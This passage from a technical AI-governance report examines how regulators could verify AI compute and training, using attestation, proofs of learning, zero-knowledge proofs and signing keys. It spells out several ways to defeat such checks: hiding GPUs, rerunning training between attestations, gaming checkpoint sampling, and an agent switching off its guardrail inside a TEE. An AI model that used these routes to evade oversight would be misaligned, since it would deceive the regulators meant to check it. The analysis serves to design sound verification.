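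Both chipmakers replied on 28 October 2025. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice with the same name as the attack, that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. "Out of scope" means that the chip was never meant to resist the attack, so whoever runs the building has to prevent it.

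The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects this defence in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), arguing that physical access is exactly the threat these protected areas are supposed to counter. According to Chuang and colleagues, the chipmakers designed server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, but many customers buy them precisely to avoid trusting the operator.

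For an ordinary customer, the chipmakers' position is reasonable. A hospital that rents machines from a large cloud company also gets armed guards, biometric locks and cameras. The Ritual post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google before moving to Apple. She thinks it was a mistake to try to eliminate the need to trust the operator, and that a cloud company has no business reason to rob its customers, since one whistleblower could destroy the company.

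That reasoning fails when a regulator is checking the operator itself. The operator owns the building, hires the guards and controls the software on the machines, and it may gain a great deal from one false report. If the attestation holds only when the operator keeps attackers away from the hardware, the regulator is trusting the company it is inspecting, which attestation was meant to avoid.

Some blockchain networks, where people have money at stake, used to let any stranger's server join if its attestation passed. According to the Ritual post, every network that published a response to TEE.fail and a similar attack a month earlier either already had other admission checks or added them.

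### What has changed since TEE.fail

No fix for existing chips is expected soon. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update cannot change the part of the processor that encrypts memory. In *TEE Anchor* (September 2026), Sakurai judged that waiting for robust hardware fixes was "not realistic as of 2026".

The industry has turned instead to proving who holds a machine. A standard attestation shows that a chip is genuine but not where it is. The Ritual post gives the example of Google's confidential virtual machines on Intel chips. The machines' attestation reports carried no signature from Google, so anyone could run Google's published firmware on a server in a basement and get a report that looked the same.

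Intel addresses this with the Platform Ownership Endorsement, which Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define as a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. The Ritual post described the tools for it as unreleased, but by September Sakurai reported that Intel was shipping them with its attestation software. Sakurai's own system does much the same for Intel, AMD and Arm designs. The organisation that runs a machine signs the chip's identifier, and a verifier takes about five milliseconds to compare this with the identifier in the attestation. The organisation can also revoke its statement without waiting for the chipmaker.

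Such statements help the hospital, which wants to know that its data are in a guarded building. They help a regulator much less, because the company under inspection would be signing them. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, and leaves physical security to the organisation. The statements would be more useful to a regulator if they came from someone who guards the machines independently of the company.

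In May 2026 Shen and Qin published a way to use software alone to extract the root seed from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with AMD's current form of protection. Anyone with the root seed can compute the key for every firmware version, and so can forge a report that appears to come from a fully updated chip. AMD told the researchers that it saw no need for action because the attack first requires exploiting a flaw that AMD had already disclosed.

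AMD's reply offers a regulator little reassurance, because the attack begins with outdated firmware, which a server's operator can choose to load. The seeds were meant to contain the damage in that situation. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so a regulator could refuse reports from that generation and accept later ones. It would have to know to do so, since nothing in a forged report would reveal the forgery.

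Ordinary software flaws are easier to deal with. In August 2026, Intel released firmware updates for high-severity flaws in the module that runs its confidential virtual machines (Intel, 2026). Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature* reported that an earlier joint review by Google and Intel had found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser weaknesses in the same module, and that Intel fixed all five vulnerabilities. After such a fix, a regulator can require the new version, and attestation is a good way to enforce that, provided nobody has extracted the keys.

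### What the measurement leaves out

Even an accurate report from a chip that nobody has tampered with covers only what the chip hashed. Anything else that affects the software's behaviour can change without changing the report.

WhatsApp's private AI service is a well-documented example. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them, but a feature that summarises messages has to process them unencrypted on a server. Meta therefore runs the feature in TEEs on AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs, and users' phones check the attestation. Before the launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the system. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, from a review that took 12 weeks of effort. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains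 the most instructive ones.

One flaw was that the system loaded configuration files after the chip had measured the software. A malicious insider at Meta could have added a setting that made the software load extra code, for instance to copy every message to a secret server. The attestation would still have passed, because the measured software was unchanged. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain and checks for dangerous ones.

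Another weakness concerned the hardware tables, which list the computer's devices for the operating system. The operator's software supplies these tables, but the measurement did not include them, so an attacker could have added a fake device with permission to read and write the protected memory. Meta wrote a custom start-up program that verifies the tables, so that tampering now changes the measurement. The Ritual post describes the same gap in Google's cloud, where Google published no signed reference values for the tables.

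The auditors also found two mistakes in how phones checked the report. First, the phones relied on the firmware to report its security patch level, which compromised firmware can misreport. They now read the patch level from AMD's signed certificate. Second, the report contained no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one protected machine could have saved its report and keys and used them indefinitely to run a fake server anywhere. Meta now ties each report to a single connection.

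Meta completely fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly fixed four. It gave reasons for leaving the other eight, which were minor. Trail of Bits concludes that TEEs can support private AI features, and that the flaws were in how Meta built and deployed the system, not in the TEE model itself. It also expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

This is encouraging for WhatsApp's users but less reassuring for a regulator, because Meta wanted the flaws found and gave the auditors time and access. The attestation would have looked valid even before the fixes. A company that wanted to evade a rule could leave such a gap open on purpose, and only someone who had studied the whole system would notice. Outsiders also need to rebuild the software from its source code and get the same hash, to confirm that the code they have read is the code that runs. Trail of Bits reports that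 Meta has made progress on this but that full reproducibility remains difficult.

A more direct test of attestation as a tool for AI safety comes from Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A guardrail is software that checks what an AI agent receives, does and answers, and blocks what it judges unsafe. Developers can claim to use one without doing so. The researchers therefore put an open-source guardrail in a TEE on Amazon's cloud, and the developer's secret agent is loaded into it afterwards. For a user's request x and the agent's response r, the TEE signs a report that contains the measurement of the guardrail program and this value:

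d = H(x, r)

The user checks that the measurement matches the public code and that d matches the conversation. In simulated attacks, the check caught all ten attempts to change the guardrail's code, all 100 attempts to alter the report, and all 100 attempts to alter the response. The protection made responses about a third slower.

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety. The content filter they used, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test, yet its attestation is as valid as a perfect filter's would be. Because the guardrail's code is public, a malicious developer can also study it and design an agent to get past it.

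Another weakness is that the chip does not measure the secret agent. If a flaw in the guardrail program lets the agent run commands inside the TEE, the agent could switch the guardrail off. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of written instructions that cannot run as code. In their tests, the AI models, including the one behind the content filter, ran on outside services. The attestation shows which service the program called, but the user has to trust that service to have run the right model. The user must also trust Amazon, which measures the code and guards the signing keys.

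A regulator could still use such a proof if the rule were "run this filter". If the rule is "do not let the agent give dangerous help", somebody has to test the filter and the agent. The attestation then adds only that the tested filter is the one in use, and only for responses that come with a report.

### Chips that send no report

Even if the chips are intact, the measurements cover everything and the approved software is safe, the company with the data centre of 10,000 GPUs could send the regulator a valid attestation for 9,900 of them and not mention the other 100.

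If each GPU performs 10^15 operations a second, the hidden 1% performs:

100 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations a second

To reach MIRI's strict threshold of 10^24 operations, it needs:

10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

The time shrinks in proportion as the hidden share grows:

| Undeclared GPUs | Share of the data centre | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,157 days |
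| 100 | 1% | 116 days |
| 500 | 5% | 23 days |
| 1,000 | 10% | 12 days |

These figures assume that the GPUs run continuously at full speed, which real training does not achieve. At 40% of full speed, the 100 GPUs would need about 289 days. A lower threshold or faster chips would shorten that time. In each case, a regulator that accounts for 99% of the chips has slowed a forbidden training run but not ruled it out.

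Better attestation cannot close this gap, because a chip produces a report only when someone requests one. Each GPU has its own certified identity, so a regulator can count the identities it has seen and conclude that at least 9,900 GPUs exist, but it cannot use the reports to establish a maximum. After TEE.fail, the regulator must interpret even the minimum carefully, since a genuine GPU report may come from a computer in another building.

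Gaps between attestations can hide as much computation as undeclared GPUs. All 10,000 GPUs together would reach 10^24 operations in about 28 hours. If the company could use every GPU for undeclared work for 14 minutes a day, it would get there in the same 116 days as with 100 hidden GPUs. An attestation describes the software a machine loaded when it started, and the operator can later restart the machine with different software. The regulator would have to request new reports often, at unpredictable times, and treat a missing answer as a possible violation. Because every large data centre has machines that are broken or under repair, the regulator would also have to decide how many missing answers to accept.

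To find the maximum, the regulator needs evidence from outside the declared chips, such as the chipmaker's sales records, inspectors' counts of the machines, or network taps and other external checks. The sales records are reliable only as far as the chipmaker is honest and knows where the chips went after the first sale. Inspectors can count only the machines in buildings they know about.

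## Checking proofs of how a model was trained

Attestation can identify the software on a machine, but some proposed rules concern how a company trained its model. A regulator might want to limit the computation used in training, or forbid training on code for cyberattacks. The company could lie when it reports what it did. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, asks how inspectors could check such reports.

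Training is a long calculation that starts from random weights. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples, measures the model's error on them and adjusts the weights to reduce it:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Anyone with the starting weights, the settings and the examples in their original order can repeat any part of the calculation, given enough chips.

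Researchers have developed two kinds of proof that a model was trained as claimed. In a proof of learning, the prover saves intermediate results and the verifier repeats a sample of the training steps. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the prover shows mathematically that it carried out every step correctly, without the verifier repeating any. Repeating a sample is practical for large models, but a prover could still forge the proof. Zero-knowledge proofs are far harder to forge, but so far they have worked only for training small models.

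### Saving checkpoints and repeating a sample

An early design, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), has the developer combine hashes of the data, the settings and the order of the batches, and sign the result. It assumes that repeating the training gives exactly the same weights, which is often untrue on real hardware. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, allowed for small differences. They wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model and to check training that a company had outsourced. Their scheme works like this:

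1. During training, the prover regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. It also records the settings, the examples in each batch and hashes of those examples.

2. The prover encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it.

3. The verifier tests whether the starting weights look random. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.

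4. The verifier chooses some segments, which are the stretches of training between neighbouring checkpoints. For each one, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the steps and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

5. A segment passes if the two sets of weights differ by no more than a set tolerance.

Shavit adapted this idea to regulation, where provers have different motives. Jia and colleagues considered a cheat who wants credit for a model without paying to train it. A forgery that costs more than training is useless to that cheat, but a company hiding a forbidden training run might willingly pay twice the cost of training for one. Shavit also wanted evidence that the record describes what the company's chips did. Each chip would log a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments, and the company would have to produce a training record that leads to those weights. The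 chipmaker would have to sign the logging firmware, so the regulator would again have to trust the chipmaker.

Storage is a practical limit, because one checkpoint of a very large model can take up terabytes. At 2 terabytes each, 10,000 checkpoints need 20 petabytes of storage, which the company has to keep until the inspection. Saving fewer checkpoints makes each segment longer, so repeating one takes more computation.

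### How many segments to check

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that repeated every training run in full would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. It therefore has to repeat only a sample of the training.

Suppose that a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier picks k segments at random. Each pick lands on a true segment with probability 1 − f, so all k picks do so with probability (1 − f)^k. If repeating a false segment always exposes it, then:

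probability of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k

When 1% of the segments are false, this gives:

- for 100 checks, 1 − 0.99^100 = 63%
- for 300 checks, 1 − 0.99^300 = 95%

Under the formula, the chance of finding a problem does not depend on the length of the run. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks are as likely to find a problem in a run of 100,000 segments as in a run of 10,000, though they repeat only 0.3% of the training instead of 3%.

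Random sampling works poorly when only a few segments are false. If one of 10,000 segments is false, repeating 300 of them finds it only 3% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it requires repeating 9,500. One false segment can hide a great deal, because a company could use it to join the beginning of one training run to the end of another. The record would then omit everything that went into the second run before the join. A verifier therefore also needs tests that take little enough computation to run on every segment, to help it choose which ones to repeat.

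The formula also fails if the prover can predict the sample. To save effort, Jia and colleagues had the verifier repeat the segments in which the weights changed most, because they expected forgeries to show up there. A prover who knows that rule can keep the changes in its false segments small, so the verifier could check 300 or even 3,000 segments without finding a false one.

A prover that can influence the sample does almost as well. If, to save time, the software derives the choice of segments from a hash of the prover's own record, the prover can work out in private which segments will be checked. If any are false, it can change an irrelevant detail in the record and try again. With 1% of the segments false and 300 checks, each version of the record has a 4.9% chance of passing, so the prover needs about 20 attempts on average to find one that passes, and it publishes only that one.

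In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the prover publishes a hash of every checkpoint before it learns what will be checked. The verifier then draws the sample using its own random numbers and asks for the checkpoints it needs. Anyone else who relies on the result has to trust that the verifier didn't tell the prover the sample in advance. The verifier must also count a missing checkpoint as a failure, or the prover could claim to have lost the ones that would expose it.

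Inspectors can use similar arithmetic to work out how many chips to examine under Shavit's scheme. For a company with 100,000 H100-type chips, each logging its weights about once every ten days, Shavit calculates that inspectors need about 771 chip inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run of 10^25 operations. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23 operations, they need about 24,300. These figures cover only chips that the inspectors know about.

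### Forgeries and repairs

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later papers showed provers could forge early proofs of learning with little computation. The fixes mostly limit the prover's choices, and each depends on assumptions that may not hold for a company under inspection.

Choi and colleagues take away the choice of starting weights and data order. Both come from a seed, a number that determines every "random" choice in the training, and the prover must compute the seed from the data:

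seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the training examples and r is a number that the prover picks. Changing one bit of one example completely changes the starting point and order. This makes it very hard for a prover to choose where training should end up and then invent data that lead there.

They also found a cheap test for every segment. A language model is temporarily better at predicting text that it has just trained on. For an example d, they define:

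memorisation = average error on unseen examples − error on d

This value should jump at the checkpoint after the segment containing d. Testing 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, plus whatever computation is needed for any segments the verifier repeats.

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. The test detected two runs joined together, a series of invented checkpoints, and segments in which the prover had skipped some of the data. It could not detect extra data, because the verifier does not have those examples. Repeating the affected segment did reveal the extra data, even when they made up only 5% of the segment, but the verifier has to choose the right segment, so a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected. The method therefore cannot rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears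 only when a user supplies a particular trigger.

The seed also has to come from data that exist before training starts. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, the model produces much of its own data during training. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitments to it.

Zhao and colleagues assume instead that provers are rational and cheat only when it pays. Their scheme is for a market in which strangers earn money by training models. A trainer who cheats gains only the cost of the skipped computation, so random checks can make honesty more profitable. A company that trains a forbidden model wants the model itself, which could be worth more than any fine. The scheme's guarantee doesn't apply to that company unless the penalty is much larger or the checks are much more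 thorough.

Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. A prover then has to commit to its record without knowing which tests it will face. The secrecy may deter cheating, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how good the tests are, so they have to trust the verifier.

Detecting code and data built to fool partial recomputation is still an open problem, according to Baker and colleagues. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) ranked cryptographic proof of training among the mechanisms that are most needed for treaty verification and least mature.

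### Chips that round differently

Even an honest prover's record will rarely match the verifier's recomputation exactly. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of additions can change the answer. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. An AI chip runs thousands of additions at once and may not combine the results in the same order every time. Results vary more between different chips and software versions, and the differences grow from step to step.

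This is why Jia and colleagues need a tolerance, which must be loose enough for honest companies to pass and tight enough to catch false segments. The right value depends on the chips, the model, the data, the settings and the distance between checkpoints, so someone has to calibrate it for each case. Jia and colleagues suggest that the law could set acceptable ranges. Whoever sets the tolerance can weaken the check, and a company has an interest in arguing for a loose one.

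A loose tolerance also changes the sampling arithmetic. If a false segment fails the comparison only with probability q, the formula becomes:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − fq)^k

With f = 1% and q = 50%, the chance of detection after 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

Dictating the seed gives the prover and verifier the same random numbers, but their chips may still round differently. Zhao and colleagues say that sharing the random numbers removes the need for a tolerance, but they acknowledge the rounding problem in a footnote and propose calculating with high precision and keeping a very small tolerance. That would be slow for large models, since AI chips get much of their speed from low precision.

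### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof of training does away with both the sample and the tolerance. The company commits to its data and proves a statement like this:

I know data D and starting weights W₀ such that H(D) = c and training W₀ on D for T steps produces weights W with H(W) = c′.

The regulator sees the two hashes, the number of steps and the training method, but neither the data nor the weights. The proof covers every step, so the regulator doesn't have to worry about a small fraction of segments being false. It also fixes how each number is rounded, so the regulator doesn't have to allow for differences between chips.

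In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) presented a proof for networks with millions of weights and knew of no earlier one that could handle that size. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, a system that proves one training step at a time. Each new proof also confirms the one before it, so the last proof covers the whole run. That proof stays the same size however long the run was.

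The first version of the Kaizen paper gave a proving time of 22 minutes a step for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a later figure of 882 seconds, or nearly 15 minutes. They compare it with ZKAudit, another system from 2024, and with their own system, which proves something different:

| System | Model | What it proves | Prover time | Proof size | Checking time |
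|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | Image network, 10.1 million weights | Training | 882 s per step | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
| ZKAudit (2024) | Image network, 3.5 million weights | Training | 328 s per step | 9 kB | 0.006 s |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion weights | One test of the finished model | 41–59 s in total | 17–20 MB | Under 0.5 s |

Checking a proof takes almost no computation, which would suit a regulator with a small budget. The obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proof. Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for a network one-twelfth the size of GPT-2. At that rate, it would need 184 days to prove 18,000 steps, the number Choi and colleagues used to train their GPT-2 model. The leading models of 2026 are vastly larger than GPT-2. In October 2026, Liang and colleagues still called a proof of the full training process prohibitively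 expensive for models built like today's language models.

### Proving what the finished model does

Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving training out of the proof. Their system proves how well the finished model does on a test, despite the phrase "proof of training" in their title. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's error on a certain kind of text or a safety score, and the company commits to the weights. The auditor picks the test texts only after that, so the company cannot tune the model to them. The company then runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights produced the reported score.

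For a text of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), proving took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights took another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, but the company does this only once per model. Liang and colleagues estimated these times by timing the main operations separately on made-up numbers of the right dimensions and adding up the results. For some operations, they interpolated between measurements. A complete proof for a real model could take longer.

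A regulator could use this proof to enforce a rule about results, such as a requirement that a model score below some threshold on a test of dangerous knowledge. The regulator could not use it to enforce a limit on training computation or a ban on certain data, because the proof would look the same however the company had obtained the weights. Choi and colleagues want to verify the training data partly because, they warn, developers can hide a model's capabilities from tests.

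Answering a user also means running the finished model, which engineers call inference, so the timings roughly indicate how long it would take to prove inference. Two earlier systems, zkLLM (2024) and zkGPT (2025), prove that a committed model produced a particular answer. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs about two operations per weight for each token. For 13 billion weights and 512 tokens, that is about 1.3 × 10^13 operations, which the chip in Liang and colleagues' tests can do in about a tenth of a second. A proof that takes 131 seconds is more than a thousand times slower. Zhao and colleagues likewise estimate that zero-knowledge methods add a thousandfold overhead or more. A company could prove a few answers that a regulator picks at random afterward, but not every answer it gives.

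### What the verifier still takes on trust

A commitment fixes the training data without showing where they came from or what they contain. A company could label a collection "public web text" when it includes stolen medical records or instructions for making weapons, and a proof of training on that collection would still be valid. A verifier that can read the data can look for such material, but if the data stay secret, someone else has to vouch for them. For example, a hospital could publish a commitment to the records it has released for training, and the company could prove that every example it used is among them. The verifier then has to trust the hospital's list. The proof also leaves out any computation used to produce the data, such as training and running another model that wrote the examples.

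A prover could present one long training run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended, so that every run stays under a legal limit. Jia and colleagues require a separate proof for any existing model that a run starts from, which prevents this if the regulator adds up all the runs in the chain. Shavit proposes that the prover generate its starting weights from a short seed with a public method, so that a verifier can confirm they were random.

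Even a genuinely random start leaves the prover some influence. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that a prover who picks the seed can bias the model and still carry out every step correctly. The seed in Choi and colleagues' scheme includes a number that the prover chooses, so a company could train with several seeds and keep the model it likes best. Tan and colleagues instead have the prover show that the finished model is close to the best possible one, however it was trained. This works only for convex problems, in which the error has a single lowest point, and training a large neural network is not a convex problem. For large networks, the verifier could supply part of the seed after the company has committed to its data.

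**The setup secret.** Some zero-knowledge proofs are only as sound as their trusted setup, whose participants must destroy the secret. In KZG, a common kind of commitment, the secret is a number τ, and the participants publish its powers in a disguised form that anyone can calculate with. The prover turns its data into a polynomial p and commits to the value p(τ). To show that p(z) = y, the prover supplies a disguised form of:

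(p(τ) − y) / (τ − z)

A prover who doesn't know τ can calculate this only if y is the true value, because otherwise x − z does not divide p(x) − y evenly. Someone who kept τ could do the division for a false y too. If many participants each contribute a part of τ, it stays secret as long as at least one of them destroys their part. A regulator that did not take part has to trust that someone destroyed theirs.

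Liang and colleagues use commitments that need no such secret. The security of these commitments depends on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms, which a large quantum computer could do. A company with such a machine could make an old commitment match different weights, so these proofs are better suited to an inspection this year than to an archive that must last decades.

A verifier who repeats training steps needs chips that can reproduce the company's results. If the verifier rents them from the company it is inspecting, the company controls the check. The verifier also needs access to the data, code and weights, which a company is unlikely to give to a rival government. Shavit proposes running the check on a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so that the company reveals its secrets only to the checking software. The company and the regulator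 then both have to trust whoever builds and guards the cluster.

Verifiers may also stop checking. Zhao and colleagues argue that if the checks work, nobody cheats, and if nobody cheats, a verifier saves money by approving everything without checking it. They propose planting harmless deviations in the training record and rewarding verifiers for finding them. A regulator could test its contractors this way. Zero-knowledge proofs largely avoid the problem, since anyone with a copy of the proof can check it in under a second.

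**The link to the model in use.** Every method in this section ends with a hash of some weights, but the company could still serve its customers a different model. Attestation can link the hash to the model in use if the chip measures the weights. A proof of inference can also do this, with the overhead described above. *Beyond Training* treats a company lying about which model it has deployed as a separate threat, and finds no mechanism for governing models in use that is adequate against a highly capable state.

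The hash may not match even when the company is honest. Liang and colleagues' system works on a copy of the model whose weights have been converted to whole numbers, which reduces the computation needed for the proof. If the company serves the original version, that version's hash differs from the one in the proof, and somebody has to confirm that the two versions behave alike. The same problem arises each time the company updates the model, which large AI services do often.

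## Finding who holds the signing keys and who can make them sign

Signed images, attestations and the chip logs in Shavit's scheme all depend on private keys. Someone has to make each key, store it, decide who may use it and eventually retire it, and it can fall into the wrong hands at any of these stages. Examining the signature will not reveal this. The checking software computes:

verify(public key, H(report), signature) = valid or invalid

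None of these inputs depends on who used the private key, so if a thief or an employee under orders signs a forgery with the real key, it passes every check.

To detect a forged signature, somebody has to compare the signatures the key's owner meant to make with those that turn up. This works only if the owner's record is complete and the forger cannot edit it.

### The life of a key

Careful owners generate a key inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs on request but does not release the key in readable form. Staff activate the key with smartcards or passwords, and computers connected to the HSM send it data to sign.

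| Stage | Who could misuse the key | What trace that would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Whoever made the key and kept a copy | None until a forgery turns up |
| Storage | A thief or administrator who can copy it | Access logs, if the owner keeps them |
| Use | Authorised staff, or an intruder on a connected computer | A normal-looking entry in the HSM's log |
| Backup | Whoever holds the spare copy | Vault records, but nothing in the original HSM's log |
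| Renewal | Anyone with an old key that still works | Signatures from a key that should have retired |
| Revocation | Anyone with the key, if verifiers don't look up its status | Failed checks by the verifiers that do |
| Destruction | Anyone who kept a copy | Signatures dated after the destruction |

Insiders are hardest to catch when they use a key, because in the log they look like authorised people doing their jobs. Investigators have not traced any of the thefts described below to a malicious insider, but in the most serious one they never learned how the attackers got the key.

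### Test keys in finished products

Most PCs have Secure Boot, which checks signatures on the software that starts the operating system. The holder of a PC's platform key can change which other keys the PC accepts. According to CERT/CC's security advisory *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature*, the PC's manufacturer should supply this key from a hardware security module (HSM). But manufacturers get much of their firmware from other companies. One supplier, AMI, gave customers test keys labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and many manufacturers shipped PCs that still contained them. The firmware's checks did not reject keys with that label.

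One of the private keys then leaked. *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024) quotes a press report that someone working for several manufacturers posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2022, protected by a four-character password. The security firm Binarly disclosed the problem in July 2024 under the name PKfail. According to the press report, more than 200 models were affected, from companies including Acer, Dell, Intel and Supermicro.

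According to Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, Binarly found the test keys by chance when it noticed the label while developing a product feature. About 10% of the firmware it examined had the problem. The share fell sharply after the disclosure, and by May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected devices among that year's releases. How often attackers used the leaked key is unknown, and CERT/CC warns that most security software cannot inspect this part of a PC.

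Matrosov and Pagani also describe how Google's security team discovered that AMD processors, including the EPYC server line, relied on an example key printed in a NIST publication. The team could therefore forge valid microcode updates without stealing a key. Microcode controls how a processor's instructions behave.

In both cases the key was unsafe before the first customer switched on the machine. A regulator should ask who generated a key and see the record made when it was generated, because later inspections of the HSM cannot show whether somebody kept a copy.

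### DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, kept its keys in hardware security modules (HSMs) in a highly secured room. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs how an intruder used them anyway. The intruder got in through outdated web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the secure network on 1 July, and took over all eight servers that managed certificates. From 10 to 20 July, the intruder had the HSMs sign false certificates for google.com and other names. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more.

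A key could sign only after someone had activated it with a smartcard. DigiNotar reported that one card had stayed in a vault throughout, but it had no record of when anyone used the others. Some keys were active because the servers regularly published signed lists of revoked certificates, and this gave the intruder a chance to use them.

A suspicious log entry could suggest misuse, but the lack of one did not rule it out. The HSM deleted its logs whenever someone switched it off, and DigiNotar had not followed the manufacturer's recommendation to store them on a separate server. The certificate software kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found evidence of tampering.

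DigiNotar had an automatic test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records. The test had stopped working, and when staff restored it on 19 July, it exposed the first forgeries. By 27 July the company had revoked 332 certificates, according to the figures in Fox-IT's *Interim Report*, and believed it had contained the attack.

It had missed a certificate for google.com, which an attacker used in August to intercept traffic meant for Google. Hoogstraaten and colleagues count 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The attack came to light on 28 August, when a Gmail user posted a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites.

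DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, it also set its online status service to approve only certificates on a list of known valid ones. Until then, the service had approved any certificate that wasn't on a list of revoked ones. The change blocked forgeries that nobody had found yet. But the company could no longer show which of its certificates were genuine, so the Dutch government and most browser makers stopped trusting all of them. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

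### Signing services and build systems in 2026

Some criminals sign up as customers rather than break in like DigiNotar's intruder. Microsoft's cloud service Artifact Signing issues short-lived certificates to software developers. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) described a criminal group that had used hundreds of cloud accounts to create more than 1,000 fraudulent certificates through the service. The group signed malware for other criminals, who paid between $5,000 and $9,000 (The Hacker News, 2026). Microsoft thinks the group very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities to pass the service's identity checks.

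Microsoft revoked the certificates, but its *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) acknowledges that the group kept adapting as Microsoft closed its accounts. An HSM doesn't protect against this kind of fraud, because the signing service is working as intended but accepting the wrong customers.

Build systems, which turn source code into finished apps, can also give attackers access to a key. On 31 March 2026, attackers released a malicious version of Axios, a widely used programming library. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated process for signing Mac apps, including ChatGPT, downloaded and ran the malicious version. The process had access to the company's signing certificate. OpenAI concluded from the order of events that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but decided to replace it anyway.

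OpenAI could also check for misuse in records that the attackers did not control. By default, a Mac blocks a newly downloaded app unless Apple has scanned and approved it, a process called notarisation. OpenAI reviewed every notarisation involving the exposed credentials and found no unexpected ones.

Signing Axios itself would not necessarily have helped. Adventures in Nodeland, a software newsletter, points out that the attacker had taken over an Axios maintainer's logged-in session. Even if the project had signed its releases, the malicious one would have carried the maintainer's real identity.

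Six weeks after the Axios attack, OpenAI announced that malicious code from a different library had reached two employees' computers. The attackers copied credentials from source code repositories that also held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no sign of misuse. The company had sped up new protections after Axios, but the two computers did not have them yet. The certificates identify OpenAI's apps and are not evidence about its models, but a regulator that plans to rely on an AI company's signed logs should ask whether the company's everyday development tools can reach the key that signs them.

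### Microsoft's 2016 key

In 2016 Microsoft created a key for signing consumer accounts' login tokens, which let people into their accounts without entering a password each time. A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and links to China, obtained the key and used it to sign its own tokens. A flaw in Microsoft's software made these tokens work for government and business accounts too. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the group broke into email accounts at 22 organisations, as well as 503 related personal accounts. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

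Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. It was still replacing its consumer keys by hand, and after a major outage linked to that process, it stopped replacing them altogether. It had no system to alert staff that an old key was still active.

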